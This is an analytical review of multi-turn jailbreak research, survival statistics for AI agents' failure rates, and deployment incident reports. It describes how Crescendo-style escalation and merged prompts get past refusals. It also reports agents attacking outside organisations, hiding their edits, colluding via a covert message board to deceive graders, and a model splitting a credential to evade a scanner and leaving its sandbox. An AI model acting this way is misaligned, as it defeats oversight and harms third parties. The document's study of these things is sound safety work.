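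Another experiment by Zhang and colleagues gives some evidence that adapting to the conversation helps an attacker. When they replaced the component that writes Crescendo's requests with the corresponding component from other attacks and kept the rest of Crescendo fixed, success rates fell substantially. The request writers in Crescendo and X-Teaming respond to the conversation so far, while those in the other three attacks plan their messages in advance. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this may explain why Crescendo and X-Teaming do better. The components also differ in other ways, so the experiment doesn't establish that adaptation caused the difference.

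### Comparing conversations of different lengths

Scripted conversations remove some of these problems. Song and colleagues assembled 10,389 attack conversations of two to six turns, all written in advance, so the attacker can't adapt to the replies. Each conversation was run once. For the harmful goals at each conversation length, they also used a separate program to write single-turn attacks and compared the success rates. The multi-turn conversations succeeded more often, and their advantage grew with the number of turns. In the categories where single-turn attacks were weakest, going to six turns raised the success rate by up to 44.8%.

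This result is consistent with conversation history weakening refusals, but the comparison favours the conversations. Song and colleagues built the collection by keeping conversations that had already succeeded often enough against a group of test models, and they trained their request writer on those successes. The single-turn attacks came from a different program and did not go through the same selection. Some of the conversations' advantage may therefore come from better-chosen attacks.

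The six-turn conversations also pursue different goals from the two-turn ones, which weakens the comparison between lengths. Looking at the categories with the lowest single-turn scores exaggerates the gain, because some of those scores are low partly by chance and a second measurement of any kind would tend to be higher.

### What happens inside the model during escalation

Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025), in *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, held the final reply fixed and varied the history before it. They used Llama 3 8B and a version of it with "circuit breakers", extra training meant to interrupt the model when it starts to produce harmful text. Automated Crescendo attacks succeeded 64% of the time on the original model and 54% on the version with circuit breakers. In earlier work, circuit breakers had cut the average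 success rate of unfamiliar single-turn attacks to 3.8%. The 54% and 3.8% rates come from different attacks with different budgets, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the history.

In the more informative experiment, Bullwinkel and colleagues recorded the model's internal activity at each word fragment of the final harmful reply in each of five successful conversations. They then used a probe, a small classifier trained on harmful and harmless single-turn exchanges, to label each pattern of activity as harmful or harmless. The probe was over 99% accurate on single-turn exchanges outside its training data.

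The probe usually labelled far more of the reply as harmful when the input contained only the last request and the reply than when it also contained earlier turns. Adding just one earlier turn usually caused the largest drop. Replacing the whole conversation with a direct statement of the harmful goal considerably raised the share labelled harmful. The reply had the same wording in every condition, so the difference arises because the history changes how the model processes the text, not because of the number of attempts.

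It is less clear how much this changes the chance of a refusal. The probe reads the model's activity while the model processes an existing reply, whereas a refusal depends on what the model would write itself. Bullwinkel and colleagues also caution that the probe may be detecting some other difference between Crescendo conversations and its training examples. All five conversations were successful attacks, so they can't show whether the same shift occurs in failed ones.

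A Crescendo request also relies on earlier turns. Someone who has been discussing a device may end by asking how people built it, without naming it again. Removing the earlier turns changes the request, because it takes away what "it" refers to as well as the harmless context.

Bullwinkel and colleagues next put the entire conversation, up to the final reply, into a single user message. The probe's results were almost identical, and the attack generally still worked. For these two models, the text of the history seems to matter much more than its division into turns or the labels marking some of it as the model's own. This may not hold for recent models that can sometimes recognise text they didn't write.

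The researchers also tried hiding the model's earlier replies from it while it generated the final one. In some conversations, the probe labelled more of the final reply as harmful, which suggests that the model's own words had helped make the topic seem harmless. In others, hiding them made much less difference, and the user's messages appeared to be mainly responsible.

### Turning a conversation into one prompt

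Ha and colleagues took 537 conversations in which human testers had succeeded, removed the model's replies, and combined the user's messages into one prompt by fixed rules. Across four models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B, the combined prompts succeeded between 70.6% and 95.9% of the time. This was as much as 17.5 percentage points higher than the original conversations.

The result is good evidence that these attacks don't need a back-and-forth with the model when they are used, since the model can receive the entire sequence at once and still comply. It is weaker evidence that a single prompt works better than a conversation. Ha and colleagues converted each conversation in three ways, and one of their scores takes the most harmful of the three replies. Any comparison based on that score gives the single prompt three attempts and the conversation one. The testers also wrote their later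 messages in response to a particular model's replies, so those messages may not fit another model's replies well.

The combined prompt still contains the earlier messages, so the conversion doesn't show that they have no effect. The conversion moves the framing that made the last request seem acceptable from the history into the query. A test of whether the history matters would have to keep the request and remove that framing.

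The testers also needed conversations to find these sequences. Once a sequence is found, anyone can send it as one message, which makes it a dangerous single query, like a many-shot prompt. A developer who tests with only the plain final requests would miss it.

### What a fair test would hold equal

To isolate the effect of history, a tester would compare replies to the same final request with and without the attack's earlier turns. The request must state the goal fully so that it means the same thing in both conditions. The tester would also need a control with a harmless history of equal length, as with many-shot prompts. The tester would collect the same number of replies in each condition and use the same judge for all of them.

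If the histories all come from attacks that succeeded on the tested model, the measured effect will be too large, because those are the conversations in which the history happened to work. The histories should include attacks that failed, and the tester should choose the goals before seeing which ones succeed.

Judging only the last reply keeps the comparison simple but can miss harm. As Zhang and colleagues note, a model may refuse the final request after giving away useful information in earlier turns. For the per-conversation rate, the judge needs to assess the whole conversation. The last reply alone is enough to measure whether the conversation history makes the model more likely to grant a particular request.

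A comparison of complete attacks needs to allow each attacker the same number of calls to the tested model, including calls whose replies the attacker discards. One attacker would send the same request repeatedly. A second would revise the request after each reply but start a new conversation each time. A third would revise it in the same way within a single conversation. The difference between the first two attackers' results measures the effect of adaptation, and the difference between the last two measures the effect of conversation history.

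*Not All Turns Matter* (2026) limits multi-turn attacks to one run of at most five turns and allows single-turn attacks roughly the same number of calls. One of its baselines, PAIR, revises its prompt after each reply without showing the tested model the earlier attempts. PAIR and the multi-turn attacks also differ in how they write their requests, so the gap between their results isn't purely an effect of conversation history.

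Two attacks that make the same number of calls can require different amounts of computation. Nguyen and colleagues point out that some attacks use other models to write or score their prompts, and that replies vary in length. They recommend reporting success at several budgets and testing the unmodified requests with as many replies as the attack gets.

For independent attempts, this takes little extra work. If k of M stored replies to a request are harmful, the chance that a random selection of N contains at least one harmful reply is

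1 − C(M − k, N)/C(M, N),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With two harmful replies among 100, the chance is 2% for one try and 19% for ten. *Depth, Not Breadth* uses this calculation to obtain success rates at different budgets from one batch of replies. It doesn't work for the turns of a conversation, where the tester has to run whole conversations and record the call at which each one first succeeds.

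## Measured failure rates over successive turns and task lengths

A tester can measure the hazard at every turn directly by running whole conversations and recording the turn at which each one first fails. Two groups have done this with scripted multi-turn tests. Others have tried to infer an agent's hazard from its success rates on short and long tasks, which requires more assumptions.

### Survival curves, censoring and the Weibull form

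A survival curve S(t) gives the share of conversations that have not failed by turn t. Some conversations end before they fail. Statisticians call these censored, because the tester doesn't know when they would have failed if they had continued.

Suppose that out of 100 conversations, 10 fail at turn one and 40 end there without a failure. Of the 50 that continue, 10 fail at turn two. We observe only 20 failures, but the hazards (the failure rates among conversations that reached each turn) were 10% and 20%. The Kaplan–Meier estimate of survival after two turns is therefore 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%, so we would expect 28 failures if every conversation had continued. This estimate is only valid if the conversations that stopped were as risky as the ones that went on. If users tend to leave when the replies are getting worse, the estimate understates the risk.

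Researchers often summarise a survival curve with the Weibull formula,

S(t) = exp(−(t/λ)^k).

The scale λ is the time by which about 63% of the population has failed, and the shape k determines how the hazard changes. The hazard at time t is (k/λ)(t/λ)^(k−1), so each doubling of t multiplies it by 2^(k−1). With k = 1 the hazard is constant, and the survival formula is the continuous version of (1 − p)ᵀ. With k = 0.6 the hazard falls by 24% at each doubling, and with k = 2 it doubles. A k below 1 describes a population in which the members that have lasted longest are the least likely to fail next, and a k above 1 describes something like wear. No value of k gives a hazard that falls and then rises.

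### Correct answers under repeated pushback

Li and colleagues tested nine models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, with 700 questions in 39 academic subjects. In each conversation, a user challenged a correct answer up to eight times, and the conversation failed at the first wrong reply. Conversations that got through all eight rounds counted as censored. The scripted challenges included "Are you sure?", a claim to be an expert, and a suggestion of a particular wrong answer. The data contain 36,951 turns.

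The risk of failure may have grown over the rounds. Of 140 test conversations, 88 failed, at round 5.7 on average. If the risk had been the same in every round and the same number had failed, the average would have been about round 3.9. However, Li and colleagues set aside a fifth of their data for testing, which should be more than 800 conversations, so the 140 may not be representative. Any rise could also be due to the script, if the more persuasive challenges tended to come late.

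Li and colleagues mainly studied what they call semantic drift. They converted each user message into numbers representing its meaning and measured the distance between consecutive messages. Large distances were associated with a much higher risk of failure. For GPT-4o, each unit of distance multiplied the hazard by about 4.7.

The simulated user's challenges are all about the same question, so the distance measures how much the wording of one scripted challenge differs from the one before, not a change of topic. Two of the eight kinds of challenge name a specific wrong answer, which makes them unlike "Are you sure?" and perhaps also more persuasive. The statistical models control for the question's subject and difficulty, the length of the message and the language model, but not the kind of challenge. Some of the effect attributed to a large distance may therefore come from a more persuasive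 challenge.

### Whether accumulated drift protects a conversation

Li and colleagues claim that drift protects a model if it builds up over a conversation. They added up the distances between messages and estimated that a higher total lengthens the time to failure by a factor of 1.4 to 2.6, depending on the model. They suggest that models that get through several shifts adapt to them.

Total drift could be high because the conversation survived, since a longer conversation has more distances between messages to add up. Suppose every message is 0.5 units from the previous one and drift has no effect on survival. A conversation that fails at round two has a total of 0.5, while one that survives eight rounds has a total of 3.5. These totals would predict survival perfectly. Medical researchers call this immortal time bias, because a patient who receives ten treatments must have lived long enough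 to receive them.

The estimates of 1.4 to 2.6 come from accelerated failure time models, which predict the round of failure from one set of summary figures per conversation. These models have this problem if the drift total stops when the conversation fails, and one result suggests that it does. Li and colleagues score their predictions by the average squared difference between the predicted probability of survival and the actual outcome, so zero is perfect. Predictions usually get harder further ahead, but these scores improved in the later rounds, reaching 0.027 for the Weibull version and 0.000 for another version at round eight. To score zero, a model must predict with certainty, and correctly, which conversations survive to the end. A model could not plausibly do this from a question's subject and difficulty, but it could do so easily if the drift total reveals the conversation's length.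 A mistake in scoring the censored conversations might also explain the result.

Li and colleagues argue that the effect is real because it also appears under a second method, Cox regression. Cox regression removes the bias from conversation length by comparing conversations that have reached the same round, but it leaves a selection bias. If large jumps do cause failures, the conversations that survive several of them will mostly be ones where the model had high confidence in its answer. Those conversations would also do better in the next round, even if no model had adapted. The same selection makes the hazard fall in a mixture of risky and safe conversations.

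Another passage in the paper describes the quarter of conversations with the most cumulative drift as high-risk, with a median survival of 4.2 rounds, compared with at least 7.8 for low-risk conversations. This contradicts the claim that cumulative drift is protective, unless the passage refers to the quarter with the highest predicted risk.

The evidence doesn't establish that accumulated drift protects a model. A better test would give every conversation the same challenges, randomly assign each one to an order with large jumps or an order with small jumps, and compare the two groups' survival curves from the start.

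The same doubt affects the warning system that Li and colleagues built from these models. It flagged 76% of failing conversations before they failed, usually two rounds ahead, but it also flagged 19% of the conversations that did not fail. If its inputs include drift totals for the whole conversation, it is using information that would not be available during a live conversation.

### Agents that wait for a larger reward

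The hazard mostly fell in the other scripted test. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) adapts the marshmallow test, in which a child can eat one marshmallow now or wait and receive two. At each of 20 steps, a simulated agent either says that it will wait or takes the single marshmallow, which counts as failure and ends the run. The researchers ran 84,540 trajectories with eight models, most of them small or old by 2026, such as GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3.1 8B.

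On average, 6.2% of agents took the marshmallow at the first step. If that hazard had stayed constant, 72% (1 − 0.938²⁰) would have failed within 20 steps, but the reported figure is 17.6%. (This seems to be an average over experimental conditions, since 14,025 failures in 84,540 runs is 16.6%.) After the first step, the hazard must have averaged only about 0.7% per step. Forecasting the whole run from the first step would therefore have overestimated the failure rate about fourfold.

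The average obscures three different hazard patterns. The hazard was low and nearly flat for GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, and concentrated in the first few steps for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. For Llama 3.1 8B and Devstral Small, it peaked early and rose again in the last six steps. A ten-step test would have missed that second rise, and a Weibull curve can't represent it.

Bogdanov and colleagues group the models loosely, placing Qwen3-235B with the nearly flat models in one part of the paper and with the early-peak models in another. The data for GPT-4o-mini include only 15 failures with a labelled reason, compared with 4,545 for Gemini, so there is little evidence for the shape of its curve. The paper's median time to failure among the agents that failed, about 17 minutes at one minute per step, also looks wrong. If half of those agents had lasted that long, the average survival time over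 all runs would be above 17 steps, but the paper reports 16.5.

Much of the early peak came from the instructions. Bogdanov and colleagues told some agents to play a child or an elderly person, and told some they craved marshmallows. At any given step, the odds of taking the marshmallow were 8.65 times as high for a "child" as for an "adult", and 5.6 times as high for a "senior". Agents with a neutral attitude to marshmallows had about a quarter of the odds of those with a craving. When the researchers removed the personas, the early peak shrank and almost every agent waited to the end. So the pooled hazard fell largely because agents with impulsive personas took the marshmallow early and left the pool. These runs may not be failures, since a model told to play a child who craves marshmallows is arguably following its instructions when it eats one.

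An agent's long record of its own decisions to wait may also have made it more likely to keep waiting, but Bogdanov and colleagues did not test this by editing the record.

The reasons agents gave also changed over time. Desire accounted for 43% of the reasons in the first six steps and 16% in the last six, while tiredness or boredom rose to 20%. Bogdanov and colleagues think the models are probably reproducing how people talk about self-control, and they don't take the explanations as evidence of what caused the decision.

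### A half-life for AI agents

The best-known data on agents and long tasks come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, records how long they take, and gives the same tasks to AI agents. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the task length, measured in human working time, at which a fitted curve predicts the agent will succeed half the time.

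In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) proposed a simple explanation for the shape of these curves, which is that an agent has a fixed chance of failing for every minute a human would need to do the task. Its success rate would then decline exponentially with task length, and the 50% horizon would be its half-life. For example, an agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-hour task would have a 25% chance of completing a two-hour task.

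The model predicts that the horizon for 80% success is ln 0.8/ln 0.5, or 32%, of the horizon for 50% success. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, the 80% horizon was 15 minutes and the 50% horizon was 59 minutes, a ratio of 25%. Ord considered this close enough given the noise in the data. He took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks, that failing any of them fails the task, and that agents rarely recover from mistakes.

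Human professionals did not fit the constant-hazard model. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, so a constant hazard would give them a success rate of about 6% on twelve-hour tasks, but their actual rate was above 20%. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting earlier errors. He also pointed out that the data combine people of different ability, which would produce the same pattern even if each person had a constant hazard.

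### Hamilton's reanalysis and Ord's change of mind

In early 2026, Gus Hamilton fitted Weibull curves to METR's data, which allowed the hazard to change with task length. In February, Ord accepted the result in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* and gave up the assumption of a constant hazard. He was convinced because the shape parameter k was significantly below 1 for every model, which means the hazard falls as a task goes on. A better fit alone would not have persuaded him, because a formula with an extra parameter always fits at least as well. The models' k values clustered around 0.6, compared with 0.37 for humans. They changed little as models improved, and nearly all the progress came from a longer time scale λ.

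The next table shows how much depends on the curve. Each row describes an agent with a 50% horizon of one hour. The last row uses the log-logistic curve that METR fits, in which each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of failure by a constant. Its slope is the average that METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives for the original tasks, about 0.6 on the log-odds scale. (That this number matches Hamilton's k is a coincidence.)

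| Curve | Success at 15 minutes | Success at 8 hours | Task length for 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard (Weibull, k = 1) | 84% | 0.4% | 52 seconds |
| Weibull, k = 0.6 | 74% | 9% | 3 seconds |
| Weibull, k = 0.37 | 66% | 22% | 0.04 seconds |
| Log-logistic, average slope | 77% | 14% | 18 seconds |

A lower k means a higher success rate on long tasks and a lower one on short tasks. The k = 0.6 and log-logistic curves differ by only three percentage points at 15 minutes, so it takes a lot of data to tell them apart there. But the task length that the agent can complete with 99% reliability differs by a factor of six between these curves, and by a factor of about 20 between the fitted curves that Ord compares.

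Hamilton found that the log-logistic curve fits slightly better overall. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull because he finds it more plausible before seeing the data, but he concludes that horizons at 99% reliability are deeply uncertain. The figures in the tails are extrapolated beyond the data and shouldn't be taken literally. The human row, for example, includes a horizon of 0.04 seconds, which is too short for any real task.

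The change of shape also affects how much a lower hazard lengthens the horizon. A web version of Ord's original essay, *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), adds that halving the hazard at all times doubles the horizon at every level of reliability. This is true when the hazard is constant. With k = 0.6, halving the hazard multiplies every horizon by 2^(1/0.6), or about 3.2, and cutting it by about a third is enough to double every horizon.

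### Why task length is not time within a run

Ord's title refers to hazards that decline "as a task goes on", but METR's data don't show how the hazard changes during a task. METR records whether an agent succeeded, and the curve compares its results on different tasks, which differ in more than length. METR describes the horizon as a measure of a task's difficulty, not how long an agent can work by itself. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they take fewer actions.

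To read the curve as a hazard within a run, we have to assume that a task of t minutes is like the first t minutes of every longer task. METR chooses tasks that are hard to split into independent pieces. Its typical example is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem. Later parts of such a task may be harder or easier than earlier ones, and we can't tell which from the curve.

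*Beyond pass@1* shows that task length can be an unreliable guide to success rates. Ten models attempted tasks in four length bands, and their average success rate was 76.3% on short tasks, 59.8% on medium ones, 50.5% on long ones and 52.1% on very long ones. If the very long tasks had been extensions of the long ones, success could have risen only by chance. The paper argues that reliability declines faster than a constant hazard predicts, and cites Qwen3 30B, which succeeded on 22% of long tasks when its short-task rate implied 33%. But average success across the ten models declined more slowly than a constant hazard predicts. The long tasks were about four times as long as the short ones, so the predicted rate is 0.763⁴, or about 34%, compared with the 50.5% observed.

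*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) finds that, in METR's task suite, the time a task takes humans strongly predicts its difficulty for AI agents overall, but only weakly between 2 and 30 minutes. If success rates by task length are read as a survival curve, a range of lengths over which tasks hardly get harder looks like a period of low hazard, even if the risk within each run never changes.

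Wang and colleagues cite a study of 1,794 coding-agent trajectories in which failures typically began early but showed symptoms late, so the way the failure rate changes over a run depends on whether a failure is counted when it begins or when its symptoms appear. They also cite figures for a GPT-4 coding agent whose edits to files eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. Some of that gap may arise because edits that fail once tend to be harder.

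### How mixed difficulty produces a falling hazard

Ord warned in a footnote to his original essay that some tasks may be harder per minute than others. Pooling such tasks makes the pooled hazard fall over time even if the hazard is constant within every task, just as pooling risky and safe conversations does.

For example, suppose an agent has a half-life of 20 minutes on half of all tasks and a little over five hours on the rest. On one-hour tasks, it succeeds on 12.5% of the first group and 87.5% of the second, which averages to 50%, so its 50% horizon is one hour. On eight-hour tasks, it succeeds about 17% of the time, compared with 0.4% for an agent with a half-life of one hour on every task.

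In METR's results, GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A 50% horizon therefore doesn't mean that a model has an even chance on each task of about that length.

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that when the curve has an overall shape of 0.6, the hazard within a task could be falling, constant or rising, and measuring the curve more precisely would not settle which. Zhao assumes that each task has its own fixed level of risk, that these levels have the same distribution at every task length, and that the hazard within a task follows a Weibull shape k. Under these assumptions, the within-task k could be any value of 0.6 or more. When Zhao simulated agents with a constant hazard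 on tasks of varying difficulty, fitting a Weibull curve gave a k of 0.53, lower than the typical value for real agents.

Hamilton's k is still useful for describing how success rates change across METR's tasks and for forecasting results on a similar mix of tasks. But it isn't evidence that an agent becomes less likely to fail in the next minute after working for an hour without error.

### What repeated runs can add

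Running each task several times gives some information about how the hazard changes within a task. If the hazard is constant, an agent is as likely to complete a one-hour task twice as to complete a two-hour task with the same hazard once, because both require two hours without a failure. If the hazard rises during a task, the two short runs are safer because neither reaches the riskier second hour. If it falls, they are less safe because the agent has to get through the riskier first hour twice.

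Zhao measures this with a Weibull model, in which the chance of succeeding twice at length t equals the chance of succeeding once at length 2^(1/k) × t. The tester plots both chances against task length and measures the gap between the curves along the length axis. A gap of one doubling means the hazard is constant (k = 1), and a smaller gap means k is above 1.

In METR's data, the gap is usually smaller. Zhao cites an analysis of the task length at which an agent has a 50% chance of succeeding in all four of four attempts. This length was about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon, which corresponds to a k of about 1.6. A constant hazard would make it four times shorter. In Zhao's own estimates, no model showed clear evidence of a falling hazard. For five leading models in METR's original suite, the estimates suggested a k above 1 even when Zhao compared only runs from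 different batches. In the newer suite, the estimates depended on how METR had obtained the human times.

This reverses the direction of Hamilton's result, but it depends on assumptions that can't be tested with the data. Runs launched together may share a technical fault, which makes their outcomes agree and raises the estimate of k. Comparing runs from different batches avoids that problem, but those runs will still nearly always agree if the agent either has the knowledge a task requires or lacks it. The gap will then be small and the estimated k large, regardless of when failures occur within runs. Zhao acknowledges that a high k may only mean that human time is a loose measure of difficulty.

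Measuring how task length affects failure rates requires testing the same task at several lengths. The running-total task used by Sinha and colleagues allows this, but few realistic agent tasks do. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) introduces a benchmark for this purpose, with families of tasks in which the number of required steps increases systematically.

### What METR's tasks can still measure

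METR has little data at either end of the curve, where the competing formulas disagree. METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and more than doubled the number that take people eight hours or longer, but only to 31. Since May 2026, METR has warned on its tracker that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks. A model that strong passes most of the suite, leaving few failures from which to estimate the curve's shape.

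METR does not report a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, all of them very short. Faulty tasks would also matter much more. If a bug made one task in fifty impossible, even a perfect agent would score 98%. METR expects horizons at higher reliability to grow at a similar rate to the 50% and 80% horizons, but we can't infer their current length from that rate.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published an update from METR in November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review, the update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite. Longer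 tasks should help show how success declines over days of work. They won't narrow the range of 3 to 52 seconds for 99% reliability, and because the human times for the longest tasks are estimates, they may make it harder to tell by Zhao's method whether the hazard rises or falls.

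## What records of deployed assistants and agents show

Developers' logs should be the most direct evidence about long conversations, because in ordinary use people decide how long to continue, whereas test suites fix the task and limit the length of a run. But outsiders mostly have to rely on developers' public statements and incident reports, which often omit how many conversations or runs they cover.

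### Statements about long conversations

After cases of people turning to ChatGPT in acute crises, OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) that its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions". ChatGPT might correctly point to a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages it might give an answer that the safeguards should have prevented. OpenAI said this happens because parts of the model's safety training may degrade as the conversation gets longer.

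This explanation implies that the risk of failure at each reply rises as a conversation gets longer. The hotline example alone isn't evidence of a rise, because a conversation can start well and go wrong later even if the risk is constant. With a 0.1% risk at every reply, about 18% of conversations would contain a failure within 200 replies. OpenAI gave no failure rates for short or long conversations, so we can't tell how steep the rise is.

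OpenAI said it was looking for ways to ensure the model still responds appropriately when someone who expressed suicidal intent in one chat later starts another. If the model does this by using information from the first chat, the second conversation depends on the first by design, and clearing the history would remove a useful warning.

In May 2026, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* announced updates to address risks that emerge gradually. A question about the dose of a medicine may be harmless at the start of a conversation but alarming after an hour of talk about despair. The same reply could then succeed in a single-turn test and fail in the conversation, even if the history did not affect the model.

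Many published rates are calculated per reply. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*, the share of suicide-related responses that met OpenAI's standards rose from 77% to 91% with an update to GPT-5. Like the rates Williams and colleagues estimate, this figure doesn't measure the share of conversations that contain a failure.

The Decoder also reports OpenAI's claim that the updated model is over 95% reliable in longer, more challenging conversations. If 95% is the share of conversations without a failure, 5% of conversations fail. If it is the share of acceptable replies, anywhere from 5% to 100% of 20-turn conversations could contain at least one bad reply, depending on how the bad replies cluster. The share would be 64% if bad replies were independent.

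### Nineteen actions in ten runs

Both individual failures and affected runs were counted for an incident at the UK's AISI. In July 2026, AISI ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models, giving the agents internet access and switching off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. These were tests rather than ordinary use, but some agents acted against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

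AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 runs. If each action had fallen in a run chosen at random, the expected number of affected runs would be

122 × (1 − (121/122)¹⁹) ≈ 18.

The actions were therefore clustered, and a forecast that treated them as independent would have put the share of affected runs at 14%, when it was 8%.

Differences between models could explain only part of this clustering. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in 9 of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs, and the other five models took none in 44 runs. If we scatter each model's actions at random among its own runs, the expected number of affected runs falls only from about 18 to 16, still well above the actual 10. For Mythos 5 alone, the expected number is about 14, and chance would produce nine or fewer only about once in 3,000 times.

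The Mythos 5 runs also differed from each other. AISI used two versions of the challenge, and in a number of runs a misconfigured prompt led the agent to wrongly believe that it had to go out of scope to solve the task. Those runs were probably riskier from the start. AISI notes that the prompt doesn't fully explain the behavior, because some agents acted the same way when they had the instructions they needed.

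Earlier actions also led to later ones. When someone publicly challenged the malicious code the agent had submitted, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. It would have had no reason to do either if it had not submitted the code. This history dependence doesn't raise the share of affected runs, because the run had already failed.

Runs also influenced each other. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge and explaining how to reuse its accounts and files, and later agents found and used them. AISI attributes most of the 19 actions to "a single sustained line of activity by one agent". Mythos 5's 17 actions were spread over nine runs, so no run can have contained more than nine of them, which is less than half of the 19. The line of activity therefore probably spanned several runs.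 If it did, the 10 affected runs include fewer than 10 independent failures.

The number of actions also depends on how analysts divide up what an agent did. Creating three fake accounts could count as one action or three. Counting them separately would make the clustering look stronger without changing the number of affected runs, so the run is a more dependable unit here. Even so, 10 of 122 may understate the share of full-length runs that would be affected, because AISI stopped every run within an hour of the security alert and may have cut some short before anything went wrong.

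### A message board between runs

The Hugging Face incident, also in July 2026, is a much larger case of dependence between runs. OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks, with each agent in a separate environment. The agents could all install software through one shared service, and some found they could use it to leave messages for each other. Agents that were "supposed to work independently" (OpenAI, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, 2026) shared discoveries and continued each other's work. They gained access to the internet and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

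In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) studied the messages and transcripts for METR. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the message board, and about 700 of those agents joined the attack.

The 1,200 agents' decisions had a common cause, so they weren't independent trials. Participation in the attack was about 20% until one agent confirmed that a way into Hugging Face's data worked and another posted a reproduction of it on the board. Of the 533 agents that had already been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% quickly joined. If the decisions had been independent, we could estimate an agent's chance of joining as 58%, with a margin of error of about three percentage points, and repeating the test would nearly always give between 667 and 733 attackers.

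Without that discovery, the other agents might have had little to join, so if the test were repeated, hundreds of agents could attack or very few. The incident is closer to one observation than to 1,200 for estimating how often a group of agents like this attacks an outside company.

Fixed differences between agents can't explain why participation rose so much within hours. The agents' written reasoning is also evidence that the messages influenced them. Wijk and colleagues report that agents recognised the attack as outside their task but joined because they thought it would help the board's wider effort to cheat the test, and because they were inclined to help their peers. OpenAI describes a case in which one agent paused over whether an action was authorised, and another set a six-minute deadline and told it to go ahead.

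A few agents had a very large influence. The agent that started the main board had concluded that its own task was impossible. About ten hours later, it passed its notes to a new agent with the same task and a larger budget, which then organised the work of hundreds of others. In a random sample of 30 agents, Wijk and colleagues found that nine had received assignments that could be traced to this organiser.

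The agents also shared a false belief. Within hours they had worked out how to generate the expected answer to any of their tasks without solving it. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and believed that a grader would inspect their transcripts and reject answers obtained this way. Many agents spent days trying to deceive this grader, which OpenAI's version of the test did not have. The false belief on the board affected hundreds of runs, whereas the false number in the ledger in Serval's experiment affected the later entries of one run.

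Differences in task difficulty contributed too. OpenAI states in its technical report on the incident that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. These were 22% of all tasks but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was nearly 50 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Agents with unsolved tasks had more reason to look for another way to succeed, and many might have misbehaved even in complete isolation. About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of the same internal research model, so nearly all of them shared any weakness in that model.

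Agents allowed more reasoning were more likely to use the board. A longer run gives an agent more chances to find the board, so participation would rise with length even if the chance at each step stayed the same. Agents that solve their task also stop early, so the runs still going include a higher share of impossible tasks. OpenAI says that agents often turned to more out-of-bounds methods as they worked. That would mean the chance at each step rises during a run, but the participation figures alone don't establish this.

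OpenAI had wiped an earlier message board on 6 July, when it rebuilt the shared service. New runs started the next day, and within 24 hours their agents were communicating again, although they couldn't read the old messages. Training may explain this. OpenAI had trained the research model during a period when agents were using improvised boards, and it found that training had rewarded such behaviour in rare cases. Clearing old messages can't remove a tendency that the model has learned.

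### Judging the whole run

Less dramatic runs can also go wrong in ways that no single step reveals. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes problems the company found when its staff began using a model designed to work alone for very long periods. Earlier models usually stopped when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying.

In one test, the model had instructions to post its results only on Slack, but the benchmark's public instructions asked for submissions on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its restricted environment, then submitted its results to GitHub. A model that persists after hitting an obstacle gets many attempts instead of one, much like an attacker with a large query budget.

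OpenAI closed the submission quickly, but other participants had already seen it, and several later record-setting entries built on it. When another company tested Claude Opus 4.7 on the same benchmark, the model also found the submission and used its ideas. The two models' results are therefore not independent, even though different companies trained and tested them.

In another case, a scanner blocked the model's attempt to use a login credential. The model split the credential into disguised pieces that the scanner didn't recognise and reassembled them later. Each step could look acceptable on its own, and a count of forbidden actions might have been zero, but the model had deliberately evaded a security control.

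OpenAI paused access to the model and built a monitor that evaluates the whole trajectory so far. If the model seems to be bypassing a restriction, the monitor can pause the run and alert the user.

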